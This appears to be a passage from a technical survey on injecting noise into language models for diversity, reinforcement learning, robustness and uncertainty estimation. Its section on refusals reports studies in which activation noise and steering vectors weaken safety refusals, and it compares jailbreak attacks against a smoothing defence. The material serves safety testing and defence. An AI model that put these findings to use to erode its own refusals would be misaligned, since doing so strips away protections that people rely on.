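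The first step probably produces most of the separation between answers. Two answers have the same activation before their first word is generated. If that activation has length 1 and √α is also 1, as in the paper's stronger setting, the two steered activations are 60 degrees apart after step 1, and the box has an area of 1.73. Steps 2 and 3 raise the area to 2.25, but only by lengthening both vectors along the direction they share. The distance between them stays at 1.41, and the angle shrinks to 48 degrees. Volume increases with length as well as separation, so maximizing it doesn't necessarily push answers apart.

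These perturbations are also large. STARS sets α to C times the square of H's largest singular value, with C = 0.1 or 0.5. For 20 identical activations and C = 0.5, each steering vector is 3.2 times as long as the activation it changes. STARS adds the vector inside one attention block, before the block's output joins the residual stream, which limits the damage. When the researchers instead added vectors with C = 0.5 to the residual stream of Gemma-1.1-2B, the model produced almost no usable output.

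In the main benchmark, TestEval, a model writes 20 test cases for a program, and the score is the share of the program's lines that the tests run. The next table compares STARS at C = 0.5 with ordinary sampling and with random steering vectors.

| Model | Temperature | Sampling | Random vectors | STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 0.2 | 1.4% | 1.9% | 39.0% |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 1.0 | 5.4% | 6.5% | 34.8% |
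| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2 | 4.7% | 58.4% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 60.0% | 71.7% | 91.1% |

Tuning the temperature doesn't close the gap on Gemma, where sampling reached at most 12.5%, at a temperature of 1.8. On Qwen3, random vectors produced more than half of the gain at the low temperature and over a third at the high one. The description of the random baseline doesn't give the length of its vectors, so some of STARS's lead may come from stronger perturbations.

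Much of the improvement on Qwen3 comes from more tests running without an error. At temperature 1.0, 12% of the tests did so under sampling, compared with 42% under STARS. With one test per program, coverage was 57% under sampling and 82% under STARS. The other 19 tests added 3 points under sampling and 9 under STARS, so greater variety accounts for only part of the gain. On Gemma, fewer than 5% of the tests ran under either method, and the share with valid syntax fell from 90% to 80% at temperature 1.0. The paper also reports Gemma's baseline coverage at that temperature inconsistently, as 5.4% in one table and 0% in another.

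STARS helped much less with scientific ideas, which GPT-4.1-mini scored out of ten. On the full benchmark at temperature 1.0, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 5.56 with sampling, 5.67 with random vectors and 5.75 with STARS. The originality score fell from 6.13 to 5.88. Across the two benchmarks, STARS increased the time per question by 2% to 66%, or at most two seconds.

Ho Khanh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering*, use a related method called SPREAD for maths. It maximizes

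det(I + (H + V)ᵀ(H + V))

which equals the sum of the squared volumes for every subset of the answers. This is meant to prevent a solution in which one answer moves far away while the rest stay bunched together. Each steering vector has a fixed length but doesn't have to be perpendicular to the others, so it can be any point on a sphere. The algorithm starts by pointing each vector away from the average activation, with a little Gaussian noise to break ties. It then takes one answer at a time, finds the direction in which the objective improves fastest, and moves that answer's vector along the surface of its sphere. It repeats this 20 times.

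SPREAD recalculates the vectors only after 100, 600, 1,100 and 1,600 tokens, and otherwise keeps adding the same ones. Each calculation takes under 1.8 seconds, even for 32 answers and activations with 16,384 entries.

The gains are small. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer, using the best of five temperatures for sampling and the best of ten settings for SPREAD.

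| Model | Benchmark | Sampling | SPREAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AIME24 | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500 | 55.8% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | OlympiadBench | 30.7% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | AIME24 | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 84.6% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | OlympiadBench | 51.0% | 52.3% |

On AIME24, the difference is one problem out of 30 for each model. SPREAD had twice as many settings to choose from, and all the runs used one random seed, so chance could explain most of these differences. On the two larger benchmarks, an AI judge counted about as many distinct approaches with SPREAD as without it.

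A small effect is unsurprising given the design. With activations of 1,536 entries, the steering vector's norm is at most about 3% or 8% of the activation's, depending on the setting, whenever the activation's norm is above 1. The vectors also enter at the model's final layer, where almost no computation remains for them to influence. They mostly shift the next-word scores directly, so they can redirect the reasoning only by changing which words the model writes.

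### Training a model to use the noise

A model could also learn to respond usefully to noise. An early example of trained noise was instead designed to teach a model new facts. A model learns a fact better when it trains on several paraphrases of the same sentence, so in *Latent Paraphrasing*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024) trained small networks in a model's early layers to produce noise that spreads the activations roughly as real paraphrases do. A learned mask reduces the noise on key words such as names. With this noise on during fine-tuning, Vicuna-7B answered 72.5% of a set of questions exactly right, compared with 66.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 68.5% after fine-tuning with real paraphrases. On another set of questions, plain Gaussian noise did nearly as well as the trained noise, with 83.5% answered exactly right against 84.1%.

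*PRISM* keeps adding noise after training, so that different noise samples can lead to different answers. Its training set has several valid answers for each prompt. For maths and code, *PRISM* chooses four answers per problem by repeatedly adding the one with the most new features, such as word sequences or program structures. For stories, it groups candidates from eight teacher models by meaning and picks from different groups.

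During training, *PRISM* adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the prompt's special tokens, such as the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. The words of the request stay clean. Each pass gets a new draw, with a standard deviation of 0.005 for stories and 0.01 for maths and code. The loss is the usual one,

−log p(y | x, noise)

where y is one of the valid answers to prompt x. It splits into two parts, −log p(any valid answer) and −log p(this answer, given that the answer is valid). The first part teaches the model to be right. The second is where the noise could come to select an answer.

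Training doesn't prevent a model from using the noise to choose between valid answers, but doing so doesn't lower the loss. Suppose a prompt has two valid answers, A and B, and each appears in half of its training examples. A model that ignores the noise and gives each answer 50% has an average loss of 0.693. Now suppose the noise moves the model to 60% for A on half the draws and 60% for B on the other half. Because the draws are independent of the answers, the preferred answer matches the training example only half the time, and the average loss rises to 0.714. If the model gives the preferred answer 90% instead, the loss is 1.204.

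A weak preference therefore raises the loss only a little, while a strong one raises it a lot. *PRISM*'s main argument assumes that a firm choice doesn't raise the loss, which is wrong for noise drawn this way. The paper concedes that a model can reach the best possible loss while ignoring the noise. It attributes the effect to training that stops before that point, because committing to one answer may be easier to learn than spreading probability correctly at every word where the answers diverge. That is a guess about training, so the case for *PRISM* rests on its experiments. A more reliable design would pair each answer with its own noise, so that using the noise lowered the loss.

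The story experiments separate the effect of the data from that of the noise. Each model wrote 30 stories for each of 100 prompts. Diversity is 100 minus the average percentage similarity between stories. AI judges scored quality out of 100. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on one of the two benchmarks.

| Training data | Noise in training | Noise in writing | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
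| Random choice of answers | no | no | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Random choice of answers | no | yes | 33.4 | 40.5 |
| Varied answers | no | no | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| Varied answers | yes | no | 37.7 | 45.4 |
| Varied answers | yes | yes | 41.4 | 51.0 |

Most of the extra diversity comes from the choice of answers. With the same varied data, using noise in training and writing raised diversity by only 1.3 points but quality by 9.2. In the other three combinations of model and benchmark, it raised diversity by 1.2 to 2.1 points and quality by 4.3 to 4.5.

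Even so, the models trained with noise seem to use it. Turning it off during generation lowered both quality and diversity scores in all four cases. Adding noise to models that had never trained with it raised diversity by 2.5 to 7.8 points but lowered quality by 3 to 6.5, which is the usual trade-off with untargeted noise. With the noise off, models trained with it were also less varied than models that never had it, as expected if the noise had come to partly determine which answer they gave. But NEFTune, a method that adds noise to all the embeddings during training only, also lowered diversity on the varied data, so training with noise may reduce variety for other reasons too.

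On maths and code, the noise made a smaller difference. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, allowed 64 attempts at each maths problem and 256 at each coding problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On AIME24, *PRISM* solved seven of the 30 problems, and the model trained on the same data without noise solved five. On the other seven benchmarks, the noise changed the score by −0.5 to +3.3 percentage points.

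### Noise during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives noise a different job. Many recent methods build on GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and a program scores them. Each answer then gets an advantage,

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r(i) is its score. Training makes words from answers with a positive advantage more likely. If one answer in a group of eight is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. If all eight are wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. Noise is useful here if it makes at least one right answer turn up on hard questions.

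A common worry is that the model's entropy falls during training until all its answers look alike. *QeRL* reports that rounding the weights to 4 bits, which saves memory and time, also raises the entropy. The rounding errors act as weight noise. They never change, however, so *QeRL* adds Gaussian noise to the scales of the normalization layers and reduces its standard deviation in stages:

σ(k) = σ(start) · (σ(end)/σ(start))^((k−1)/(K−1))

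where k is the current stage and K is the total, usually ten over about 600 training steps.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, after training Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. NF4, MXFP4 and NVFP4 are 4-bit formats. All rows except the last are for models trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

| Weights during training | 3B model | 7B model |
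|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| NF4 | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| MXFP4 | 73.4% | 86.4% |
| NVFP4 | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| NVFP4 with added noise | 83.7% | 90.8% |
| 16-bit, training every weight | 84.4% | 91.2% |

The table doesn't support the claim in *QeRL* that the 4-bit models are consistently better than the 16-bit ones, since two of the three 4-bit formats finished below 16-bit LoRA on the 7B model. NF4 reduced this model's accuracy the most before training (from 76.3% to 70.5%) and also finished last, so more rounding error doesn't simply mean better exploration. Higher entropy can also be a sign of damage, since a model that has lost information spreads probability over more answers. The cleanest test of noise compares NVFP4 with and without added noise, which raised the smaller model's score by 0.4 points and the larger one's by 2.3.

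Bai and colleagues, who hold one perturbation of the weights for each full attempt, had to deal with a mismatch. A noisy copy of the model writes the answers, but training updates the clean model. They therefore multiply each word's contribution by

w = min(p(clean) / p(noisy), C)

where the two probabilities are those that the clean and noisy models give to the word, and C is a cap. If the noise raises a word's probability from 2% to 20%, the word counts for only a tenth as much. This keeps training stable but also discounts the very words that the noise introduced. The correction treats each word separately, though, so a good step later in the answer keeps its full weight even if an unlikely word led to it.

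Their method also adjusts the amount of noise. Before each batch, the clean model writes two trial answers to every question. If the answers are more alike than usual and the model is more confident in them, the noise goes up by a fixed factor. Otherwise it goes down. Training is about 8% slower than with a fixed amount of noise. Bai and colleagues report more varied solutions than ordinary GRPO produces, and more problems solved when the model gets 128 or 256 attempts. Noise should help most with this many attempts, since ordinary training tends to make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) learns the distribution of the weight noise during training. It reports that this can improve the final model and speed up training without requiring more answers.

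There is less evidence on activation noise in training. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) trains models that take both images and text, adding Gaussian noise to the last layer's activations while the model reads the prompt. The noise is proportional to the activations' magnitude and shrinks to zero over the course of training, and the models are evaluated without it. The last layer's output is used only to calculate the next word, and no later token attends to it, so the noise can directly affect only the first word of each answer. The rest of the answer changes only because the model continues from a different first word. The method takes little compute, but choosing among several first words might achieve the same thing.

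*N-GRPO* (2026) argues against adding Gaussian noise to token embeddings. The embeddings are spread very unevenly over the available directions, so equal noise in every direction may not correspond to any sensible change of word. *N-GRPO* instead mixes a token's embedding with those of neighbours that have similar meanings. Latent reasoning models need a source of noise to vary the vectors they reason with, such as Gaussian noise or the dropout in *Dropout-GRPO* (2026). *Beyond Imitation* (2026) raises a similar objection to Gaussian noise in these models, that it explores without limits, and adds a reward for coherent reasoning to keep the vectors meaningful.

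*PRISM* also tested its models as a starting point for reinforcement learning, with the noise on while they wrote their practice answers. On all the maths and code tests, the trained models solved more problems within 64 attempts than models that started from ordinary fine-tuning. At a temperature of 0.7, they solved 38.3% of AIME problems, compared with 33.3% for the ordinary models. The starting models differed in their data as well as their noise, so these results don't show how much the noise contributed.

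Noise during training isn't always productive, and one attempt to unlock a hidden ability by training on noised samples failed.

### Access, cost and evidence

All these methods need a model whose internals the experimenter can read and change, which rules out most commercial models. Their other requirements differ a great deal.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
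| EAST | Activations | 25 completions for every logged prompt, once | A shuffled vector had no effect |
| STARS | Activations of parallel answers, at every token | 2–66% more time per question | Higher test coverage than random vectors on two small models |
| SPREAD | Activations of parallel answers, at four points | Up to 1.8 seconds per calculation | Gains of 0.1 to 3.3 points over the best temperature |
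| *PRISM* | Weights and training data | Several valid answers per prompt, then fine-tuning | Higher story quality than the same data without noise, in four comparisons |
| Noise in reinforcement learning | Weights and the full training process | Little beyond the training itself | 0.4 and 2.3 points from added noise in *QeRL* |

*PRISM* has the strongest evidence that noise itself is useful, because its experiments switch the noise on and off separately in training and in writing. It is also the hardest to set up, and its main benefit in those comparisons was quality, which doesn't follow from the argument about selecting answers. For someone who can't retrain the model, EAST is the least demanding option once the vector exists, but it has been tested only on simple games with two choices. STARS produced much larger gains than SPREAD, but with much larger perturbations. Comparing STARS with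 random perpendicular vectors of the same length would show whether its optimization helps.

Noise is easiest to justify in reinforcement learning when the training run is already planned, because it adds little compute and the finished model can run without it. But the reported gains are modest, and most of the evidence is about weight noise. A researcher using activation noise this way would need to compare it with weight noise and with a higher sampling temperature, using the same number of practice answers for each.

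## Checking what noise does to accuracy, consistency, instructions and refusals

A model with far too much noise in its activations writes gibberish, which is easy to notice. Less noise can leave the text fluent but make the model break more of the rules in its prompt, change its answers from run to run, or comply with requests it would normally refuse, so each of these side effects needs its own test. In the story study, for example, residual noise never caused a collapse, but it made Phi-4-mini break more rules.

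### Which abilities fail first

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* tracked what small looped models lost as the noise increased. The researchers gave eight models harmful requests, trivia questions and creative tasks. They added Gaussian noise where the loop begins, to the activations of the prompt tokens but not the generated ones, and always chose the most likely next token. The models that read the prompt only once, Ouro and LoopUS, failed in stages.

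| Relative amplitude | What happened |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 (0.5 for LoopUS) | Answers stayed intact |
| 2 | Text stayed fluent, but the models misread requests and refused unreliably |
| 4 or more | Broken text, or fluent text about something unrelated |

At a noise amplitude of 2, Ouro-1.4B refused 25% of the safety-related requests, down from 73%. Counting refusals alone would greatly overstate the harm, because most of the lost refusals didn't become harmful answers. Of 73 answers that changed, 12 followed the harmful request, 24 answered a harmless misreading of it, and 25 started reasoning but never reached an answer.

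The same noise seemed to make the reasoning versions of Ouro refuse more often, but this may be partly an artefact of the test, which looked for refusal phrases only in the first 400 characters. Nearly every answer without noise opened with a reasoning trace, which could push a refusal past that point, and most of these traces disappeared when noise was added.

Three other models, which receive the original prompt again on every pass, kept their usual rates of refusals and broken text even at an amplitude of 50. They were also trained with loops that start from random activations, so their resistance to noise isn't surprising. Still, the result suggests that a clean copy of the prompt protects a model. In an ordinary transformer, adding noise only to newly generated tokens leaves a clean copy of the prompt available through attention.

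The paper's main text describes adding noise only to the last prompt token, but its appendix describes adding it to the whole prompt. The collapse at 4, where models wrote as if they had never seen the request, fits the appendix's description better.

### Consistency, and why average accuracy can hide changes

Consistency is how often repeated runs on the same input give the same answer. If n runs give the answer a on c(a) occasions, the chance that two of the runs agree is

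agreement = Σ c(a) · (c(a) − 1) / (n · (n − 1))

Five runs that answer A, A, A, A and B have an agreement of 60%, because 6 of the 10 pairs of runs match. *NoisyCoconut* (Jerge and Evans, 2026) compares five runs with different noise using a simpler measure, the number of runs that share the most common answer (5/5, 4/5, 3/5 and so on). This is easier to read but less precise, since A, A, A, B, B and A, A, A, B, C both count as 3/5, while their agreement is 40% and 30%.

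Average accuracy doesn't measure consistency. Suppose two models answer the same ten yes-or-no questions several times, and both are right 70% of the time. The first always gets the same seven right and the same three wrong, so its answers to a repeated question always match. The second has a 70% chance of being right each time it answers any question, so two of its answers to the same question have only a 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% chance of matching.

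Something similar happened to refusals in Huginn, one of the looped models that reread the prompt. Under the strongest noise, 14 of its 90 refusals disappeared and 15 of its 1,260 other answers became refusals, so its refusal rate stayed at 7%. Similarly, in the rounding-error test on maths problems, 19 of 100 answers were right in only one of the two number formats, but the average scores were one point apart.

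An experimenter should therefore compare the clean and noisy answers question by question. If b answers change from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, out of N questions, then

change in accuracy = (c − b)/N

share of questions affected = (b + c)/N

If noise is equally likely to help or hurt, c − b typically varies by about √(b + c). With 19 changed answers, that is about 4, so a difference of one is no evidence that noise helps or hurts.

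The clean model needs the same test, because its answers already vary between samples at temperature 1 and only the additional disagreement is due to the noise. The number of possible answers also matters, since random guessing gives 50% agreement on yes-or-no questions and 10% on questions with ten options. High agreement doesn't make an answer right, because a model can repeat the same mistake under every noise draw.

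### Refusals under random noise

Noise can weaken refusals. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025), Shahani and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open models and found that the rate of harmful outputs rose by up to 27%. Deeper safety fine-tuning gave no extra protection. The models' step-by-step reasoning remained largely intact.

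It is unclear from the abstract whether the 27% increase is relative or in percentage points. From a starting rate of 20%, for example, a relative increase would give 25.4%, while an increase of 27 points would give 47%. The 27% is also the largest increase reported, so it doesn't indicate the typical increase.

*The Rogue Scalpel* (2026) reports a similar effect from steering in a random direction, which amounts to reusing a single noise draw. The steering raised models' compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

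Part of the effect occurs because a model that refuses every harmful request can only change by refusing fewer of them. Noise that changes decisions at random lowers a rate that starts at 100% and raises one that starts at 0%, even if it has no tendency to favour compliance.

Refusals also depend heavily on the first few words of an answer, because a model that opens by agreeing usually goes on to help, while an opening apology usually leads to a refusal. When the two openings are almost equally likely, noise can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from it. A maths solution can often still reach the right answer after its opening words change, which may be why reasoning held up better in the tests by Shahani and colleagues.

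### Steering vectors that overlap with refusal

With steering vectors, the effect on refusals is more predictable. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It measured how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests, with and without simple "jailbreak" wording meant to get around refusals. Depending on the trait, steering raised this rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. The largest changes came with jailbreak wording, and changes for plain requests were typically under 15 points.

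A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of its vector's effect. For example, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The vector's overlap with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Li and colleagues measured the overlap as a cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction made harmful answers more common. With one type of jailbreak wording, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in the five larger models, but almost none in the smallest.

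Qwen2.5-14B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between a random vector and the refusal direction is typically only about 0.014. According to the relationship Li and colleagues fitted for this model, a random vector as long as a typical steering vector would change the rate of harmful answers by only 2 or 3 points, and would be equally likely to raise or lower it. Overlap with the refusal direction therefore probably isn't the main reason random noise weakens refusals.

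If overlap causes the harm, removing it should help. With r as the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the corrected steering vector is

v' = v − (v · r) r

Removing the overlap reduced the average effect on harmful answers by only 15% to 25% in most cases, which is surprisingly little given that the overlap explains most of the variation. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers recreate the removed part. The overlap they measured may largely be a marker for other, related overlaps.

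In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) instead use optimization to find the direction to remove. Their method, CAST, tries to restore refusals of harmful requests, on the condition that the steering vector keeps its intended effect and the model refuses no more harmless requests than it did without steering. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers over three traits and seven types of prompt.

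| Steering vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Averages understate the problem. For Llama, the highest rate for any combination of trait and prompt type rose from 4.7% without steering to 51.2% with the original vector. It was 51.4% after removing the refusal direction and 8.3% after removing the learned one. The corrected vectors kept 88% to 113% of the intended effect, depending on the model. The results also held for three types of jailbreak that the optimization hadn't used.

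Both limits were necessary. In a test on Llama, dropping the limit on false refusals left their rate 13 percentage points above the unsteered model's, and dropping both limits left it 50 points above. A model can have a low rate of harmful answers just because it refuses almost everything.

The same correction is easy to apply to noise. Subtracting (e · r) r from a noise vector with 4,096 entries removes only one of its dimensions, so the noise would be about as useful for exploration as before. But random noise overlaps so little with any one direction that the correction might not protect refusals much.

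### One noisy run and a vote over many

Noise can also make a model safer if a system combines many noisy predictions. Randomized smoothing, which began as a defence for image classifiers, adds different noise to each of many copies of an input and returns the most common prediction. An attacker's changes often depend on exact details that the noise disrupts, while the ordinary content survives.

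Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, adapted this to generated text. Their method, RESTA, makes ten copies of the user's message and adds different noise to the embeddings of each. The model predicts the next token from each copy, and RESTA adds the most common prediction to the answer in all ten. After 20 tokens, the voting stops and the model finishes the answer using the message without noise. The first 20 tokens usually determine whether the model refuses.

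The next table compares each model with and without the defence. AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers. IFEval measures the share of prompts on which the model follows every checkable instruction, such as a word count.

| Model and attack | Successful attacks | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, optimized string of tokens | 94% → 9% | 61.5% → 57.7% | 47% → 31.4% |
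| Vicuna-13B, persuasive rewriting | 84% → 50% | 61.5% → 60.5% | 47% → 44.4% |
| Vicuna-13B, random search | 96% → 44% | 61.5% → 59.2% | 47% → 34.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, random search | 69% → 0% | 51% → 48.9% | 38.3% → 36.8% |

The defence worked best on Vicuna against optimized strings, which probably depend on exact tokens. Persuasive rewriting uses ordinary language, so it still works under noise, much as a normal request does.

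Instruction-following declined much more than the judge's preference for the answers. In the first row, the AlpacaEval score fell by 4 points, while the IFEval score fell by almost 16, a third of its original value. An experimenter who checked only whether the answers still looked good would have missed most of this damage.

The type and amount of noise also differ between rows, whereas a real defender would have to choose one setting without knowing the attack. One setting with stronger noise cut the success rates of the first two attacks to 2% and 30%, but the IFEval score fell to 27.5%. Because every test used ten copies, the results don't separate the benefit of voting from that of the noise.

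The arithmetic of voting shows why combining runs can matter so much. Suppose that each noisy run has a chance q of giving a harmful answer to a particular request, with an independent noise draw for each run. The chance that at least 6 of 11 runs are harmful is

Σ C(11, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(11−j), for j from 6 to 11

where C(11, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of 11.

| One run is harmful | Most of 11 runs are harmful | At least one of 11 is harmful |
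|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0006% | 43% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 91% |
| 60% | 75% | Almost 100% |

A majority vote strengthens whichever answer is already more common. If the model has a 20% chance of answering a harmful request, voting makes that chance small, but it increases a 60% chance. Voting also doesn't help if 20% is an average across requests and the model always answers the same fifth of them and always refuses the rest.

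The last column matters most for exploration, which keeps all the outputs instead of voting on them. More attempts raise the chance of at least one harmful answer, just as they raise pass@k.

For a classifier, voting can also come with a guarantee. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that no change to the input shorter than

R = (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the winner. Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances of the most common and second most common predictions under noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If the split is 84% to 16%, R is about s. The vote only estimates these chances, so the guarantee holds at a chosen level of confidence. As *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes, more voters make the result more reliable and enlarge the region it covers.

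The region is still small. In 4,096 dimensions the noise has a length of about 64s, and the guarantee in this example covers only changes up to a sixty-fourth of that length. Hase and colleagues report measured attack rates for RESTA. These rates are weaker evidence than a guarantee, but they cover the much larger changes that real attacks make.

### A test list

1. Run the whole setup at zero amplitude. Jerge and Evans found that gpt-oss-20B wrote degenerate text at every noise level because of how their method fed activations back into the model, so the noise wasn't to blame.
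2. Measure accuracy on the same questions with and without noise, and count the answers that changed in each direction.
3. Measure agreement over at least five noise draws per question, and compare it with the clean model's agreement at the same temperature.
4. Test instruction-following with rules that a program can check, such as length, format and required words. An AI judge's overall preference isn't a substitute.
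5. Test refusals on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound harmful. Sort the answers into harmful answers, refusals, misreadings and incoherent text, and read a sample of each. If no answer in 100 independent runs is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.
6. Flag degenerate text automatically. The looped-model study counted an answer as broken if more than half of its five-word sequences were repeats or if fewer than 30% of its characters were letters or digits. Compare the result with the clean rate, because one of its models, which had no instruction training, broke down on 52% of adversarial prompts even without noise.
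7. Repeat the tests at each amplitude, and stop raising it when the first one fails. Fluency is likely to be among the last abilities to go, so it shouldn't set the limit.

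## Using noise to estimate uncertainty and calibrate confidence

A language model that doesn't know an answer usually gives one anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and grading encourage this, because guessing when uncertain improves test scores. A guess can read as smoothly as a fact, so a reader can't tell from the text which answers to check.

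Activation noise may help to distinguish known answers from guesses. If an answer stays the same under small random changes to the activations, the model is more likely to have known it, and if the answer keeps changing, the model is more likely to have been guessing. In the flip formula, the chance that noise changes a word depends on m/(s|g|), where m is the word's lead over the runner-up, s is the noise scale and |g| is the sensitivity of that lead to the activations. We can already get m from the output probabilities of a single clean run, so noise adds information only if |g| differs between known answers and guesses.

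### From noisy runs to a score

1. Run the question K times, with a new noise draw for each run.
2. Take the final answer from each run and group equal answers together.
3. Let p(a) be the share of runs that gave answer a, and compute the entropy H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a).
4. Flag the question if H is above a chosen threshold.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a word problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. Two of three runs give 3 bolts and one gives 4, so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3 and the entropy is 0.92 bits. The entropy would be 0 bits if all three answers matched and 1.58 bits if all three differed.

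Answers are easy to group when they are numbers or multiple-choice letters. For free text, someone has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and they usually use a second model to do this.

A small K can also give false reassurance, because the runs may all agree by chance. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, five runs will all agree 17% of the time, and ten runs will all agree 3% of the time.

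### Splitting the entropy

The total entropy mixes two kinds of uncertainty. If p₁, …, p_K are the answer probabilities under each draw and p̄ is their average, then

H(p̄) = (1/K) · Σ H(p_k) + D

The middle term is the average entropy within a draw, and D is the disagreement between draws. Suppose that a question has two possible answers:

| Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Total | Average per draw | Disagreement |
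|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is what we'd expect for a question about a coin toss, where every version of the model is equally uncertain. In the top row, each noisy model gives one answer a fairly high probability, but which answer depends on the noise. Statisticians call the average per draw "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from the question, and D "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) notes that D is never negative and is zero only when all the draws give identical probabilities.

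The best-known way to get such draws is Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016. It leaves dropout on after training and treats each random pattern of dropped units as a different model. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses it with 100 samples and a dropout rate of 10% to calculate the same three quantities for each token. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses 30 samples per question and takes the standard deviation of each answer's probability across them. In the table above, the standard deviation would be 0.4 for the top row and 0 for the bottom row.

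However, the token-level study found that D rises with the dropout rate, so a disagreement of 0.53 bits means little by itself, and scores are comparable only between questions tested with the same amount of noise.

Calling D "what the model hasn't learned" also requires that the noisy models could plausibly have resulted from the same training. A theoretical argument supports this for dropout if the model was trained with it, and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists Monte Carlo dropout among the methods that need full training. No such argument supports adding Gaussian noise to a finished model, because the experimenter simply picks s. *TokUR* (2025) instead makes random changes to the weights, restricted so that each matrix's output can move only along the few directions that the matrix amplifies most. This is a more principled way to choose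 the direction of the noise, but the experimenter still has to choose its strength.

The split also takes a lot of computation for long answers. On a multiple-choice question, one run gives the probability of every option. For a worked solution, the experimenter has to sample several answers from each draw, because one answer per draw gives only the total uncertainty. Ten draws with ten answers each means generating 100 answers.

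### Ranking is not calibration

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 50% is no better than random guessing. If three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 83%.

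Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether the numbers themselves are accurate. It sorts N answers into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. A related measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and it reflects both ranking and calibration.

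A method can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 70%. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 50%, so its confidence scores can't help anyone choose which answers to check. Another model is right half the time, and gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 100%, but its ECE is 45%.

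*Unsure but Certain* (2026) studies LLaDA, a diffusion language model, on maths problems with noisy prompts. Rescaling the confidences with a temperature broke up a cluster of scores that had contained 99.2% of the model's errors, leaving 0.4% there, but didn't change the ranking score.

### Finding wrong answers

Liu and colleagues provide the main evidence that activation noise improves ranking. They tested five models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on grade-school maths (GSM8K), commonsense questions (CSQA) and trivia (TriviaQA). Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.5, with or without noise. For the noisy runs, they drew uniform noise once per answer, kept it fixed throughout that answer, and added it to the MLPs in roughly the top third of the layers. The paper gives the maximum noise value as 0.05 in one place and 0.07 in another. The AUROC scores are as follows.

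| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 51.4% → 57.1% | 59.0% → 61.7% | 68.7% → 69.4% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 65.9% → 72.5% | 75.1% → 76.6% | 82.0% → 82.0% |
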